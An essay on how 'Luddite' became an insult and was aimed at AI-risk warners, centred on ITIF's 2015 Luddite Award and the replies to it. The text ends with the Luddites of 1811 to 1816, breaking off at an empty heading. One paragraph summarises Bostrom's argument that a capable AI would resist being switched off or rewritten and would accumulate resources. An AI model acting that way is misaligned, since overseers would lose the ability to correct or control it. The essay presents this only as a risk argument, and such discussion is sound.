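# The Luddite Accusation Against People Who Warn About AI, from the 2015 ITIF Award Onward

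## What "Luddite" came to mean, and the AI warnings of 2014 and 2015

Today, "Luddite" means a person who opposes new technology, and it usually implies that they do so out of fear or ignorance. The word comes from the English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 in disputes over pay, work and the customs of their trades. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about artificial intelligence (AI), and named the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking among them. Others have since made the same accusation against more people who think that advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. This section explains how the name of a workers' movement became an insult, and what Musk, Hawking and the others had said about AI by the end of 2015.

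### From a movement to an insult

The earliest example in *Luddite* (2025), an entry on the etymology website Wordorigins, comes from a London *Times* report of 30 January 1812 on the breaking of frames at Ruddington. Until the middle of the twentieth century, writers seldom mentioned Luddites, and when they did, they meant those machine-breakers. The entry's first example of the general sense comes from a February 1947 *Houston Chronicle* column about atomic energy. In it, George Sokolsky denied that he wanted "a Luddite attitude toward atomic energy" and then asked for more regard for its social consequences. The entry's earliest modern example is therefore a disclaimer attached to a warning about a dangerous technology. One column proves little about who started the habit, but the same disclaimer appears repeatedly in later decades.

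Google's counts of words in scanned books show use of "Luddite" rising about 300-fold between 1960 and 2000. The Wordorigins entry treats the exact figure as unreliable but the increase as probably real. It attributes the rise to computers and to the word's wider meaning, which gave people more occasions to use it.

Brian Merchant, a journalist who has written a history of the Luddites, dates the contempt much earlier. In National Geographic's *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally*, he blames the British state, which wanted the rebels to look foolish and had influence over many newspapers. The two accounts are compatible. The movement's bad reputation may well be as old as its defeat, but people seem to have started calling their contemporaries outside the textile trade Luddites only in the 1940s.

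C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a scientist, made the best-known early use of "Luddite" as an insult in a lecture at Cambridge. Snow (1959), in *The Two Cultures*, argued that scientists and literary people had almost stopped talking to each other, and that literary people had never tried to understand the industrial revolution, let alone accept it. "Intellectuals, in particular literary intellectuals, are natural Luddites," he said. His examples included John Ruskin, William Morris, Henry David Thoreau and D. H. Lawrence, and he dismissed their alternatives to industry as little more than "screams of horror".

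Snow's complaint was moral. He held that industrialisation was the only hope of the poor. He would respect the strength of feeling of people who rejected it for themselves and accepted hunger, the deaths of most of their children and a life twenty years shorter. He had no respect for people who would impose that choice on others, even passively. He said the poor had left farms for factories wherever they had the chance, as fast as the factories could take them. His own grandfather left school at ten and never rose above maintenance foreman in a tramway depot, but still thought he had done a lot compared with his own grandfather, who was probably an illiterate farm labourer.

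Snow applied the word to a different kind of person from the machine-breakers of 1811, who were workers defending their own living. His Luddites were comfortable, educated people who had done well out of the industry they disliked, did not understand it, and would let poorer people suffer the consequences of their distaste. He saw scientists as the opposite of Luddites, saying they "had the future in their bones". A Luddite scientist would therefore be close to a contradiction in terms, which helps to explain the confusion when people later called scientists and engineers Luddites.

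In the 1990s some critics of technology took the name for themselves. Chellis Glendinning, a psychologist in New Mexico, had been studying people who fell ill after exposure to pesticides, asbestos, radiation and drugs, and saw in them something like the original Luddites. Glendinning (2012) recalled writing a manifesto for the American magazine *Utne Reader* in 1990. In that text, *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto* (1990), she wrote that "Neo-Luddites are not anti-technology", and she favoured solar, wind and water power and tools that their users can understand. She also called for dismantling nuclear, chemical, genetic engineering, electromagnetic and computer technologies, and television. I think her denial is sincere in the sense that she wanted other machines in place of these, but it is also fair to describe her programme as opposition to most modern technology.

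The writer Kirkpatrick Sale, who called himself a neo-Luddite, made the name famous. In January 1995 he took a sledgehammer to a computer on stage at an *Utne Reader* forum. Bauerlein (1996), in *The Luddites are Back*, also describes Sale's $1,000 bet with Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine on whether technology would have wrecked or saved the world by 2020. Sale used the label as loosely as any opponent of the movement did. In his survey of the movement, which circulates as Crow's Nest Distribution's *The Neo-Luddites*, he finds a Luddite spirit in asbestos victims' groups, French farmers protesting against trade rules and Indian coal loaders resisting mechanisation, although few of them had chosen the name.

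The word also became associated with Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs against people he connected with modern technology killed three over 17 years. American newspapers printed his manifesto in 1995. Sale thought it was badly written but admitted that he and Kaczynski shared "a great many views".

MIT Technology Review's *Look Out for the Luddite Label* (1997) opens by noting that people say "I'm no Luddite, but…" before even the mildest criticism. The columnist argued that the label keeps sceptics out of policy debates, and cited a Clinton administration panel on computers in schools that included no prominent doubters. The example shows that the organisers left critics out, but not that they used the label to do it. Some critics still half-accepted the name. At a New York conference in February 2001, the activist Jerry Mander introduced the speakers as "leading critics of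 technologies—Luddites, if you will". Reason's hostile report, *Rage Against the Machines*, called the whole gathering "neo-Luddite".

### Bill Joy's essay of 2000

Bill Joy was harder to classify as a Luddite. He was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had been the key designer of Berkeley Unix, an influential operating system, and had worked on the Java programming language. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired* in April 2000, Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics differ from earlier dangers because their products, such as an engineered germ or a self-copying machine, can multiply, while a bomb goes off only once. Nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and large installations, but these technologies might need only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within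 reach of small groups. Joy also thought that computing power might make an intelligent robot possible by 2030, and that such robots might then replace humanity.

He proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people should give up developing the technologies that are too dangerous and limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. He accepted that enforcement would require inspection on a larger scale than ever before, and that this would mean some loss of privacy and trade secrecy.

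Joy expected the accusation. A passage by Kaczynski, which Joy had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, had helped set off his worries, and he quoted it at length. He wrote that Kaczynski "is clearly a Luddite" but that saying so did not refute the argument. After describing his own career, he wrote, "I trust it is clear that I am not a Luddite".

Most of Joy's published critics agreed that he was not a Luddite, or at least did not call him one. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, introduced him as "No luddite". They objected that he had looked at technology in isolation and left out the governments, markets and protest movements that slow it down and redirect it. They repeated that he was no Luddite in a chapter of *The Invisible Future*, adding that Luddites might have "gleefully jumped on the Joy bandwagon". Virginia Postrel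 was much ruder in Reason's *Joy, to the World*, but she did not call him a Luddite either. She called the essay childish and accused Joy of wanting "a static world". She also called his policy totalitarian, arguing that a ban would mean watching every garage and basement on the planet. The Extropy Institute, which wanted to use technology to transcend human limits, also avoided the word in its reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). The reply argued that relinquishment would disarm responsible people and leave the sick without cures.

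The word did appear in less formal places. On 13 March 2000, the day Markoff (2000) reported Joy's essay as news, Clark (2000) posted *Luddites are everywhere!* to a mailing list. Clark called the essay's content "pretty standard Luddite stuff" and found it bizarre only that Joy had written it. The Foresight Institute's *Issues raised by Bill Joy still being debated* reprints a line from Kurzweil's website about Joy's "apparently neo-Luddite calls" to give up broad areas of technology. Both remarks are more about Joy's proposals than about Joy himself, whose record made it awkward to call him a Luddite.

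### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

Fourteen years later the discussion had narrowed to AI. Its central text was *Superintelligence* (2014), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford. Bostrom gave no firm date for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. He asked whether people could keep control of such a system, and argued that they should work on the problem well before they needed the answer. He also argued for slowing technologies that raise existential risk and speeding up those that lower it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects.

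The core worry is that a system will pursue the goal its makers gave it, which may differ from the one they had in mind. It could do harm this way without hating people. Bostrom imagined a machine given the goal of making people smile, which finds that the surest method is to paralyse their faces into permanent grins. In a weak system, such a mistake is a nuisance that engineers can correct. A very capable system would have a reason to prevent the correction, because it could not reach its goal if somebody switched it off or rewrote it. It would also have a reason to gather money, computing power and materials, which help with almost any goal. Its makers could therefore lose the ability to fix the mistake just when it became dangerous. The argument does not depend on consciousness, and Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, called self-awareness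 a "red herring". Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology.

Most of the public encountered the worry in a much shorter form. Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. At MIT that October, he called it probably humanity's biggest existential threat, suggested national and perhaps international regulatory oversight, and said that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". Newspapers repeated the remark about the demon far more often than his suggestion of oversight.

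Hawking spoke to the BBC in December 2014, in an interview prompted by an upgrade to the software that helped him communicate. He said that the primitive AI of the day had proved very useful, but he feared machines that could match or surpass people. Full AI, he said, could "spell the end of the human race", because it might redesign itself ever faster while slow biological evolution held humans back. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, was calmer when he answered questions on Reddit in January 2015. He expected that machines would at first do many jobs, which should be good if managed well, but that a few decades later their intelligence would be strong enough to be a concern. He did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

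These warnings were a few sentences each, given in answer to questions or posted on social media, and contain little argument. Two open letters organised by the Future of Life Institute show more clearly what the people behind the warnings wanted done.

The January 2015 letter called for more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", so that they do what people want. It came with a list of research topics that included employment, the law on driverless cars, computer security and the long-term control of very capable systems. It did not call for a ban, pause or limit on AI research. Its tone was hopeful. It raised the possibility of ending disease and poverty, and its phrase "potential pitfalls" was milder than Musk's earlier talk of demons. Musk then gave $10 million for research of this kind. Even a sympathetic report in Gizmodo described the letter as a warning of "an apocalyptic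 threat", which is closer to the interviews than to the letter's text.

The July 2015 letter called for governments to ban offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control", meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a person deciding. The ban would not cover cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones, for which humans choose the targets. The signatories thought autonomous weapons were feasible within years, and feared an arms race that would make them cheap, plentiful and available to terrorists and dictators. The danger they described did not involve superintelligence. They compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported treaties against chemical and biological weapons.

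Hawking and Musk signed both letters, and thousands of AI researchers signed one or the other, so it was easy to confuse them. ITIF listed the letters as separate nominees for its award, but its president, Robert Atkinson, wrote that the battle against autonomous weapons was "much like the fight over artificial intelligence". The requests were quite different, though. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still want a treaty on autonomous weapons. Wanting more research on controlling AI is also compatible with believing, as Atkinson did, that battlefield robots would save soldiers' lives.

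## The 2015 Luddite Award: nominees, vote and first replies

ITIF had given its Luddite Award only once before giving it to people who warned about AI. In giving the first award, ITIF sided with Tesla, Elon Musk's car company, against four state governments. Between the two awards, it hosted a public debate on AI in which its president agreed with much of what his later nominees were asking for.

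### ITIF and its funders

ITIF is a nonprofit, nonpartisan institute founded in 2006 that studies technology policy and tries to influence it. Robert Atkinson, its founder and president, has served on advisory commissions under five American presidents. The institute believes that innovation is "almost always a force for good". When a new technology threatens an established industry or occupation, ITIF opposes protecting the old business and wants governments to speed up the change and help displaced people adapt.

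ITIF wants governments to fund research, and it claims some credit for parts of the CHIPS and Science Act, a large American programme of public investment in computer chips and science. This does not fit very well with VentureBeat's explanation of the 2015 nominations, which it attributed to America's "tech-libertarian mindset". Because ITIF wants legislators to fund AI research, it has an obvious reason to care about what frightens them.

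Companies, foundations and individuals fund ITIF. *Our Supporters*, its list of current donors of more than $10,000 a year, includes Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, the AI company Anthropic and Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, along with drug makers, railways, film studios and most of the big American phone and cable companies. The list gives no amounts and is poor evidence of who funded ITIF in 2015. Claims about its funding that year come mostly from opponents. Free Press, a campaign group that ITIF had nominated for the 2014 award, called it an "industry-funded think tank" in *Phone & Cable Companies Have Dictated the Rules for Far Too Long* (2015). A second attack, *For Telco Industry Hacks, Progress Is Just Another Word for Crony Capitalism*, counted internet providers and their trade groups among ITIF's backers.

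Both critics were arguing with ITIF about internet regulation, where the interests of phone and cable companies are easy to see. I doubt that donors explain much about the AI nomination. Musk was a technology magnate putting money into AI, and given its published principles, ITIF would have disliked his warnings regardless of who funded it.

### The awards for 2014

On 5 January ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees for its first Luddite Awards and asked the public to vote for the worst. It nominated Vermont for requiring labels on genetically modified food, France for stopping Amazon from shipping books free, and New York State for its treatment of Airbnb. It also nominated the National Rifle Association (NRA) for opposing "smart guns" and the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation for its position on health records technology. Another nominee was "the media and pundits" who claimed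 that robots were killing jobs.

A month later ITIF (2015) declared Arizona, Michigan, New Jersey and Texas the winners, with 34 percent of the vote. The NRA came second with 27 percent, and a group called Stop Smart Meters came third with 15 percent. The four states had stopped Tesla from selling its electric cars directly to customers. According to HuffPost's *Anti-Tesla States Jabbed With Luddite 'Award'*, they had acted under pressure from car dealers' associations and relied on decades-old rules meant to protect small dealerships. Less than a year after this first round, ITIF nominated Musk, whose company the states' restrictions had hurt.

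On 18 March 2015, New Jersey changed its law to let makers of zero-emission cars sell directly at up to four locations. In ITIF's *Lifting of Tesla Ban is a Win for Consumers, Environment* (2015), Atkinson welcomed the change, although he would have preferred no limit, and withdrew the state's award. New Jersey could reverse its position by passing a bill, but Musk and Hawking had passed no law, so they could only have stopped talking or talked differently.

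The 2014 report also offered an explanation of why people become Luddites. In *Warding Off General Ludd*, Loeb quotes its definition of a Luddite as "one who resists technological change" and its claim that a "longing for a simpler life from the past" lies behind all ideological Ludditism. ITIF (2015) acknowledged that other opponents have economic motives, which fits the car dealers better. Neither motive fits Musk or Hawking. AI was not about to threaten either man's livelihood, and Musk's wish to settle Mars does not suggest a longing for a simpler life.

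Loeb, a writer and librarian sympathetic to the original Luddites, thought the institute's real target was any attempt by governments or public interest groups to regulate technology. That fairly describes most of the first list, but not the journalists, who were included for spreading worry about robots and jobs. Their inclusion is the closest precedent for what ITIF did next.

### The panel of June 2015

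On 30 June 2015 ITIF held a discussion in Washington. Its announcement, *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* (2015), attributed the spread of fears about AI largely to popular culture and mentioned that year's film villains, as the nominee report would again in December. Krakovna's *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares* (2015) lists five speakers. Stuart Russell sat on the board of the Future of Life Institute. Nate Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on controlling very capable AI. The others were Manuela Veloso, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, and Atkinson. Russell and Veloso had research grants from the Future of Life Institute.

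FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* quotes Soares telling the audience, "The call to action is not, 'Stop doing AI.'" He objected that the world was putting thousands of person-years and billions of dollars a year into making AI more capable, and very little into making it conform to human goals. Russell said that AI would threaten humanity only if people made it a threat, and he compared it with climate change and nuclear weapons, where the damage can become irreversible.

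Veloso was the most relaxed. She did not expect anyone to combine language, planning and the other abilities in one machine, and she said that even a hair dryer carries some risk. Arkin criticized his own profession more harshly than anyone else on the panel did. "Not all our colleagues are concerned with safety," he said, according to Computerworld Norway, and he told the audience not to leave the matter to roboticists, whom he called "an arrogant crew". He later suggested that researchers applying for federal grants should describe the social implications of their work, without an ethics panel judging what they wrote.

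In ITIF's own account, *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, Atkinson agreed that work to build safety into future AI "should be happening now". He objected to dwelling on the threats because he thought "doomsday scenarios" could dry up research funds or provoke a backlash that would halt progress. The speakers guessed that superhuman AI might arrive in anywhere from 5 to 150 years, but they generally agreed that researchers should look into ways of making machines perform as designed. Despite her doubts, Veloso wanted more money for building protections into AI.

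Nobody on the panel wanted to stop AI research or opposed safety work. Atkinson still accused some of the panellists of advocating Luddism, according to FedScoop. He was already using the word six months before the award, and he applied it to people whose practical requests he largely shared.

### The ten nominees

On 21 December ITIF (2015) announced the nominees for its second award and opened an online poll. In the order of the announcement, they were:

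1. "Alarmists" touting an AI apocalypse, with Musk and Hawking named among them.
2. Campaigners for a ban on "killer robots", including Hawking and the linguist Noam Chomsky.
3. Vermont and other states, for limiting automatic licence plate readers.
4. Europe, China and others, for favouring taxi drivers over the passengers of car-sharing services.
5. The American paper industry, for opposing electronic labelling.
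6. The governor of California, for vetoing radio tags in driving licences.
7. Wyoming, for "effectively outlawing citizen science".
8. The Federal Communications Commission, for limiting innovation in broadband. Next TV's *ITIF Nominates FCC as Innovation Killer* explains that the commission had decided to regulate internet access as a common carrier service, like the telephone.
9. The Center for Food Safety, for fighting genetically modified food.
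10. Ohio and other states, for banning red light cameras.

Six of the ten entries concern governments that had used their powers. The paper industry, the Center for Food Safety and the campaigners against autonomous weapons had no such powers, but each was trying to block a particular product or practice. ITIF's case against the AI "alarmists" was instead about the effect of what they said.

The press confused the first two entries almost at once. Blum, in *The People Calling Elon Musk a Luddite Are Trolling the Future*, wrote that Musk and Hawking headed the "alarmists" because they had signed the July letter on autonomous weapons, but that letter was the basis of the second entry. Gizmodo Australia more plausibly connected the first entry with the January letter on AI research.

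The nominee report added Bill Gates to the named alarmists. Price (2015), in *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'*, quotes the report's main reasons, that fully autonomous AI was about a century away and that frightening stories made research harder to fund. In the report, Atkinson also summarized Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* poorly, writing that in Bostrom's view superintelligent machines "will seek to enslave or exterminate us". That is much closer to the films Atkinson was complaining about than to Bostrom's argument, which doesn't depend on the machines being hostile.

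The timing was unlucky for ITIF. SpaceX launched and landed a rocket on the day of the announcement, and Musk and others had just founded OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company, with a commitment of $1 billion. The Kurzweil Library's *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’* (2015) pointed out that ITIF had not mentioned OpenAI.

### The December replies

Russell and Tegmark answered three days later. They noted that Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, and Norbert Wiener, who founded the study of control and feedback in machines, had warned that superhuman AI could cause trouble for humanity. ITIF had not named either man, but its reasoning would also apply to them. If Turing, Wiener, Gates and Musk were all Luddites, Russell and Tegmark wrote, "then the word has lost its meaning". They added that the movement's goal was to ensure AI research could continue, by keeping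 its results beneficial.

This argument works well against the December announcement. ITIF had defined a Luddite, in the wording Price quotes, as "someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies", and ITIF (2015) described neo-Luddites as people who want a world "largely free of risk, innovation, or uncontrolled change". Those are claims about what people want, and the four men's careers are good evidence against them. But a distinguished career in one technology does not prove that someone is right, or even open-minded, about another, so the argument does not settle the dispute about AI.

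Russell and Tegmark also accused Atkinson of seeming to suggest that researchers should hide risks to humanity to protect their funding. That goes further than ITIF's record of his remarks in June, when he supported safety work but objected to "harping" on the threats. Still, he never explained how a scientist who believed that AI might kill everyone could warn people effectively without doing what he considered harping.

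Andrew Maynard taught at Arizona State University's School for the Future of Innovation in Society. In *Why a famous technologist is being branded a Luddite*, Maynard (2015) agreed with ITIF that innovation drives growth and prosperity, but argued that ITIF had missed the importance of innovating responsibly. He cited two European Environment Agency reports on products, such as asbestos and the industrial chemicals PCBs, that did great damage after people ignored or overlooked early warnings. He also asked whether the organisers of that month's international summit on human gene editing were neo-Luddites or "simply responsible scientists" for saying that altering inheritable genes in patients would be irresponsible until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed.

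I think the gene-editing summit is a better example than asbestos, because it shows that scientists who work on a technology and want it to succeed sometimes ask for a delay in one use of it. Asbestos shows that some warnings turn out to be right, which ITIF could accept without changing its mind about AI. Maynard even thought that Musk did not go far enough, because Musk responded to the dangers of AI by founding another AI organisation and so speeding up its development. Maynard ends the article by writing that if asking such questions makes someone a Luddite, "count me in!"

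Journalists mostly sided with Musk. Blum could find "no plausible definition" of Luddite that would include him. Several still applied the insult to other people. Gizmodo Australia defended the right to warn about AI without "being branded a Luddite", but said most of the other nominations made sense.

### The vote and the citation

On 19 January 2016, after a month of voting, ITIF announced that the AI alarmists had won with 27 percent of the vote. It did not publish the number of votes or the shares of the other nine nominees.

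The result can show which entry was most popular among the people who voted. Ten equally popular entries would have received 10 percent each, so 27 percent is a respectable score, but the runner-up's share is needed to tell how close the contest was. The NRA had finished second with the same percentage a year earlier. The winning entry's 27 percent would be 27 votes if 100 people voted and 2,700 if 10,000 did. Even the larger number would not measure public opinion, because the voters themselves chose whether to take part. They had to have heard of the poll, and much of the coverage was about Musk, so some may have picked the one famous name they recognised. ITIF, not the voters, decided that all ten nominees belonged on the list, so the accusation should be read as the institute's own.

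Atkinson changed the accusation when he announced the result. "Do we think either of them personally are Luddites? No, of course not," he said of Musk and Hawking in ITIF's release. He called them "pioneers of science and technology" and conceded that few people invested as much in AI research as Musk. But he said they had "unquestionably given aid and comfort to an increasingly pervasive neo-Luddite impulse" by demonizing AI. ITIF (2016) also reproduced his remarks to the technology site CNET, where he called Musk "the antithesis of a Luddite" and said it was not wrong to ask for safe and responsible AI, but "the problem is their tone scares people."

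Americans know the phrase "aid and comfort" from the treason clause of their constitution, where it describes helping the enemy. In December ITIF had presented the award as a way to expose people who "want to foil technological innovation". In January it accepted that two of the people it had named did not want this, and instead faulted them for the effect of their words on others. ITIF did not mention Russell and Tegmark or Maynard in the announcement, but Atkinson had abandoned the claim they had challenged most strongly.

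The new accusation is harder to answer with a list of achievements because it is about the effects of the warnings. Musk's rockets and cars show that he likes technology, but not that his remark about "summoning the demon" was harmless, and a famous engineer may well frighten people more than an obscure one. To support the accusation, Atkinson had to show that the warnings frightened the public and policymakers, that frightened people would support AI less, and that AI would then develop more slowly. He said in the release that the loss of support was "likely" but gave no example of it.

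Atkinson's complaint about the tone of the warnings also depends on whether they were true. An engineer who reports faulty brakes gives some comfort to people who hate cars, but nobody thinks the engineer should have kept quiet. Atkinson could reply that the AI warnings were more like a false alarm, because he forecast that such machines were a century away. If that forecast was wrong, scaring people may have been the right thing to do.

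His complaint has some force against Musk's and Hawking's spoken remarks. Even Patel, who found it ridiculous to call the men Luddites, thought that talk of an apocalypse fed public fears (*Tech Think Tank Gives Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking Annual 'Luddite Award'*). The complaint has much less force against the milder January letter. ITIF was also in a poor position to criticize anyone's tone, since it had called its nominees the "worst of the year's worst innovation killers" and now accused the winners of "feverish hand-wringing" and of stirring up "fear and hysteria".

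### Perelman's objection and the end of the awards

Atkinson granted that Musk and Hawking were not Luddites, which raised the question of why they had won a Luddite Award. In *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, published in ACM Ubiquity in February 2016, Lewis Perelman, who had earlier written about innovation for a US Commerce Department workshop, called the use of the label a dishonest way to cut short debate about the problems that innovation raises. He thought that many alarms about vaccines, genetically modified food and electromagnetic fields were unsupported or bogus, but that the honest response was to point out the errors. He asked whether supporters of the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, or of the agreement to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals, were "all mere Luddites".

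Perelman compared the prize with the Golden Fleece Awards, which Senator William Proxmire gave out monthly from 1975 to 1988 to ridicule wasteful public spending, often targeting government-funded research. Ed Catmull, a co-founder of the film studio Pixar, later argued that the fear of public humiliation had discouraged scientists from taking risks. If so, ITIF wanted more risk-taking but was using a method that discourages it. The comparison is clever, but it overstates ITIF's power. Proxmire was a senator who voted on public budgets, while ITIF could do little to Musk or Hawking.

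Perelman was also not quite fair to his opponents. He wrote that ITIF presumed all innovation to be good, but ITIF's phrase was "almost always". He remarked that Atkinson had, as far as he knew, made no substantive contribution to science or technology, and speculated that the awards were meant to please tech companies that funded ITIF. Both remarks are odd in an essay that objects to attacking the person. ITIF had also given reasons for the nomination in its report. Perelman's point holds better for the public, most of whom would have seen only a headline about Musk and the Luddites. Musk's argument had reached them in much the same way, through his remark about a demon.

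ITIF no longer gives the award, and the rounds for 2014 and 2015 seem to have been the only two. Perelman also objected that ITIF was wrong about the original Luddites, a point Loeb had already made at greater length about the first round. ACM Ubiquity's essay argued that the Luddites had not tried to stop all innovation in the textile industry, and that the machines they smashed were threatening "quite realistically" to put them out of work.

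## What the Luddites of 1811 to 1816 objected to

Perelman and Loeb were right that the original Luddites did not oppose all new machinery, but the Luddites' objections varied by trade. *'Engines of Mischief'* (Randall, 2006) starts with three threatening letters that manufacturers in different parts of England received within three weeks in the spring of 1812. Two came in the name of Ned Ludd and the third from a "General Justice". The first writer wanted better pay and better stockings, and did not ask for any machine to be removed. His letter, which included a drawing of a gallows, told a stocking merchant near Nottingham that no knitter in four nearby places would take work except at "full price full fashion and proper price and size". The second writer gave a cloth finisher near Holmfirth, in Yorkshire, until the end of the next week to take down "those detestable Shearing Frames", or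 300 men would come and destroy them. The third gave a cotton manufacturer in Stockport seven days to remove the machines that prepared his yarn for steam-powered looms.

Ned Ludd was probably imaginary. In the story, he was an apprentice knitter. His master told him to "square his needles", meaning to adjust the mechanism of his machine, and he flattened it with a hammer instead. The letters in his name are some of the best evidence of what the machine-breakers wanted. Binfield presents a selection in *Luddites and Luddism*, and his *Writings of the Luddites* (2004) contains nearly 200 more documents. The letters need to be read with some care, because anybody could sign as Ludd. One letter to a Gloucestershire clothier, in which the writer promised to shoot farmers unless they sold grain at a fair price, turned out to be from a 15-year-old employee.

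### The framework knitters of the Midlands

The first Luddites made stockings and lace in Nottinghamshire, Leicestershire and Derbyshire. They worked on the stocking frame, a hand-operated knitting machine that William Lee had invented about two centuries earlier. They did not object to the frame, since they made their living with it.

Few knitters owned their knitting frames. Most rented them by the week and owed the rent even when they had produced nothing. Merchants called hosiers paid them by the piece, and some paid partly in goods instead of money. After the peace of 1802, people with no connection to the trade bought frames as an investment. This drew more workers into the trade, and the knitters accused the new owners of being among the first to cut pay. By 1811 demand for stockings and lace was falling, and so were piece rates.

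The wide frame caused more trouble than any other machine. A knitter made a proper, "full-fashioned" stocking as a tube. On a wide frame he could knit a flat sheet of fabric, and someone then cut stocking shapes from it and sewed them up the back. These "cut-ups" were cheap, and the knitters thought them shoddy. They also took much less skill, so hosiers could give the work to women and to apprentices with little training. Employing people who had not served a full apprenticeship was known among knitters as "colting".

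The knitters objected to how wide frames were being used. They had worked on them for years, making pantaloons and other goods, without dispute. In December 1811 the *Nottingham Review* explained that men were breaking frames "not for being upon any new construction" but because the goods made on them were worthless and "deceptive to the eye". The rival *Nottingham Journal* and the Duke of Newcastle both thought the knitters were attacking a new invention. Randall's account of the trade supports the *Review*.

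The knitters also believed the law was on their side. Charles II had granted their company a charter, which they read as allowing only full-fashioned stockings and permitting the destruction of frames that made "spurious articles". In January 1812 "Ned Lud's Office, Sherwood Forest" issued a declaration citing the charter as its authority. In a Luddite song of that winter, Lud's wrath is "entirely confined to wide frames" and to employers who cut the old prices.

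A modern reader may not sympathise with all of these objections. The knitters were partly defending a barrier that kept women and cheaper workers out of the trade, and by late November they were also breaking some frames because women worked them. The buyers of cut-ups, who presumably could not afford anything better, had no say.

### From the first complaint to the hammer

The Nottinghamshire dispute began early in 1811, when knitters in the village of Arnold broke into workshops and removed the jack-wires from frames that were making cut-ups, which stopped the frames without ruining them. The hosiers refused to compromise. On 11 March knitters from the villages marched into Nottingham to tell their employers about their hardships, and left quietly after the magistrates called out troops. Later that day a crowd at Arnold broke fifty frames. More attacks followed, and on 26 March a public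 meeting of hosiers condemned the violence but recommended that the whole trade pay the "OLD PRICES" for full-fashioned work.

That agreement seems to have lasted through the summer. In the autumn trade got worse and hosiers made more cut-ups. A "Mr H" at Bulwell, probably the hosier Edward Hollingworth, received a letter from Ned Lud telling him to pull down his frames, stop paying in goods and have the work done in full fashion. On the night of 10 November a party attacked Hollingworth's house. The defenders drove them off with gunfire and killed one man, but the others regrouped and forced their way in. They smashed the furniture and every wide frame but left the standard frames alone.

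The knitters negotiated throughout. That November some silk hosiers agreed to pay sixpence more per pair, and the workmen published an address of thanks listing the firms that had signed. Any hosier could see that it was safer to be listed. But nobody could enforce an agreement across the whole trade, and a hosier who paid the old price had to compete with others who did not. When it became clear that many hosiers would ignore the new terms, the attacks resumed.

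The town corporation then set up a secret committee of officials and hosiers, with about £2,000 for rewards. Ned Lud replied on 23 December with a proclamation promising death to anyone who gave information to the "Corporation Silley Committee" (transcribed in The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*). By the end of January, the Luddites had destroyed nearly a hundred frames in a week, according to the *Nottingham Journal*. The town clerk admitted he could hardly find a knitter who did not support them.

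This mixture of meetings, public letters, price lists and sabotage looks more like a strike than a panic about technology. In an 1814 letter quoted in *The machine breakers* (Hobsbawm, 1952), the same town clerk explained why the knitters broke frames. They were then on strike against a firm whose workers mostly owned their frames, so the firm was vulnerable to a simple refusal to work. Most firms controlled their workers by renting them frames, and the clerk thought breaking those frames was perhaps the most effective way to put pressure on the firms.

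### The croppers of Yorkshire

Randall writes that the conflict in Yorkshire was much more directly one of man against machine. Croppers finished woollen cloth by raising its surface and cutting it level with heavy hand shears. They were skilled men with one of the strongest craft unions outside London. The gig mill raised the surface and the shearing frame cut it, so together the two machines could replace nearly everything a cropper knew how to do.

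Old statutes had regulated the trade, and the croppers had relied on them to keep gig mills out. The owners of the new large mills campaigned for repeal, and Parliament abolished the statutes in 1809 after enquiries in 1803 and 1806. The croppers had therefore already tried legal means and lost. Randall, drawing on Binfield, thinks this explains why the Yorkshire letters are more menacing than those from Nottingham, where Ned Ludd still hoped to reach terms with the "gentlemen" hosiers.

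The attacks began in February 1812 around Huddersfield. Men with blackened faces surrounded a workshop, broke the frames, answered a roll call by number and marched off. They were often selective. At Honley, James Brook had already taken his new shearing frame apart out of fear, and the Luddites smashed the pieces but left his hand shears undamaged. At other workshops they also destroyed shears and cloth.

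By early April most of the small finishers who had bought frames had either dismantled or lost them. Many had bought them reluctantly because they could not otherwise compete with the big mills, which were still running. At Horbury about 300 men broke into one of these mills and did £700 of damage. At Rawfolds the owner, William Cartwright, had fortified his mill and stationed soldiers inside. He and the soldiers beat off an attack with musket fire, and two of the attackers died of their wounds.

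After that some of the croppers turned to murder. They shot at Cartwright and missed, and before the end of April they killed another mill owner, William Horsfall, as he rode home from market. Others raided houses for guns. One party told a finisher who had already lost his frame that if he fired at them, his wife and children would "be corpses in Ten minutes". Accounts that stress the justice of the Luddites' grievances tend to cover this violence only briefly.

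### The cotton districts

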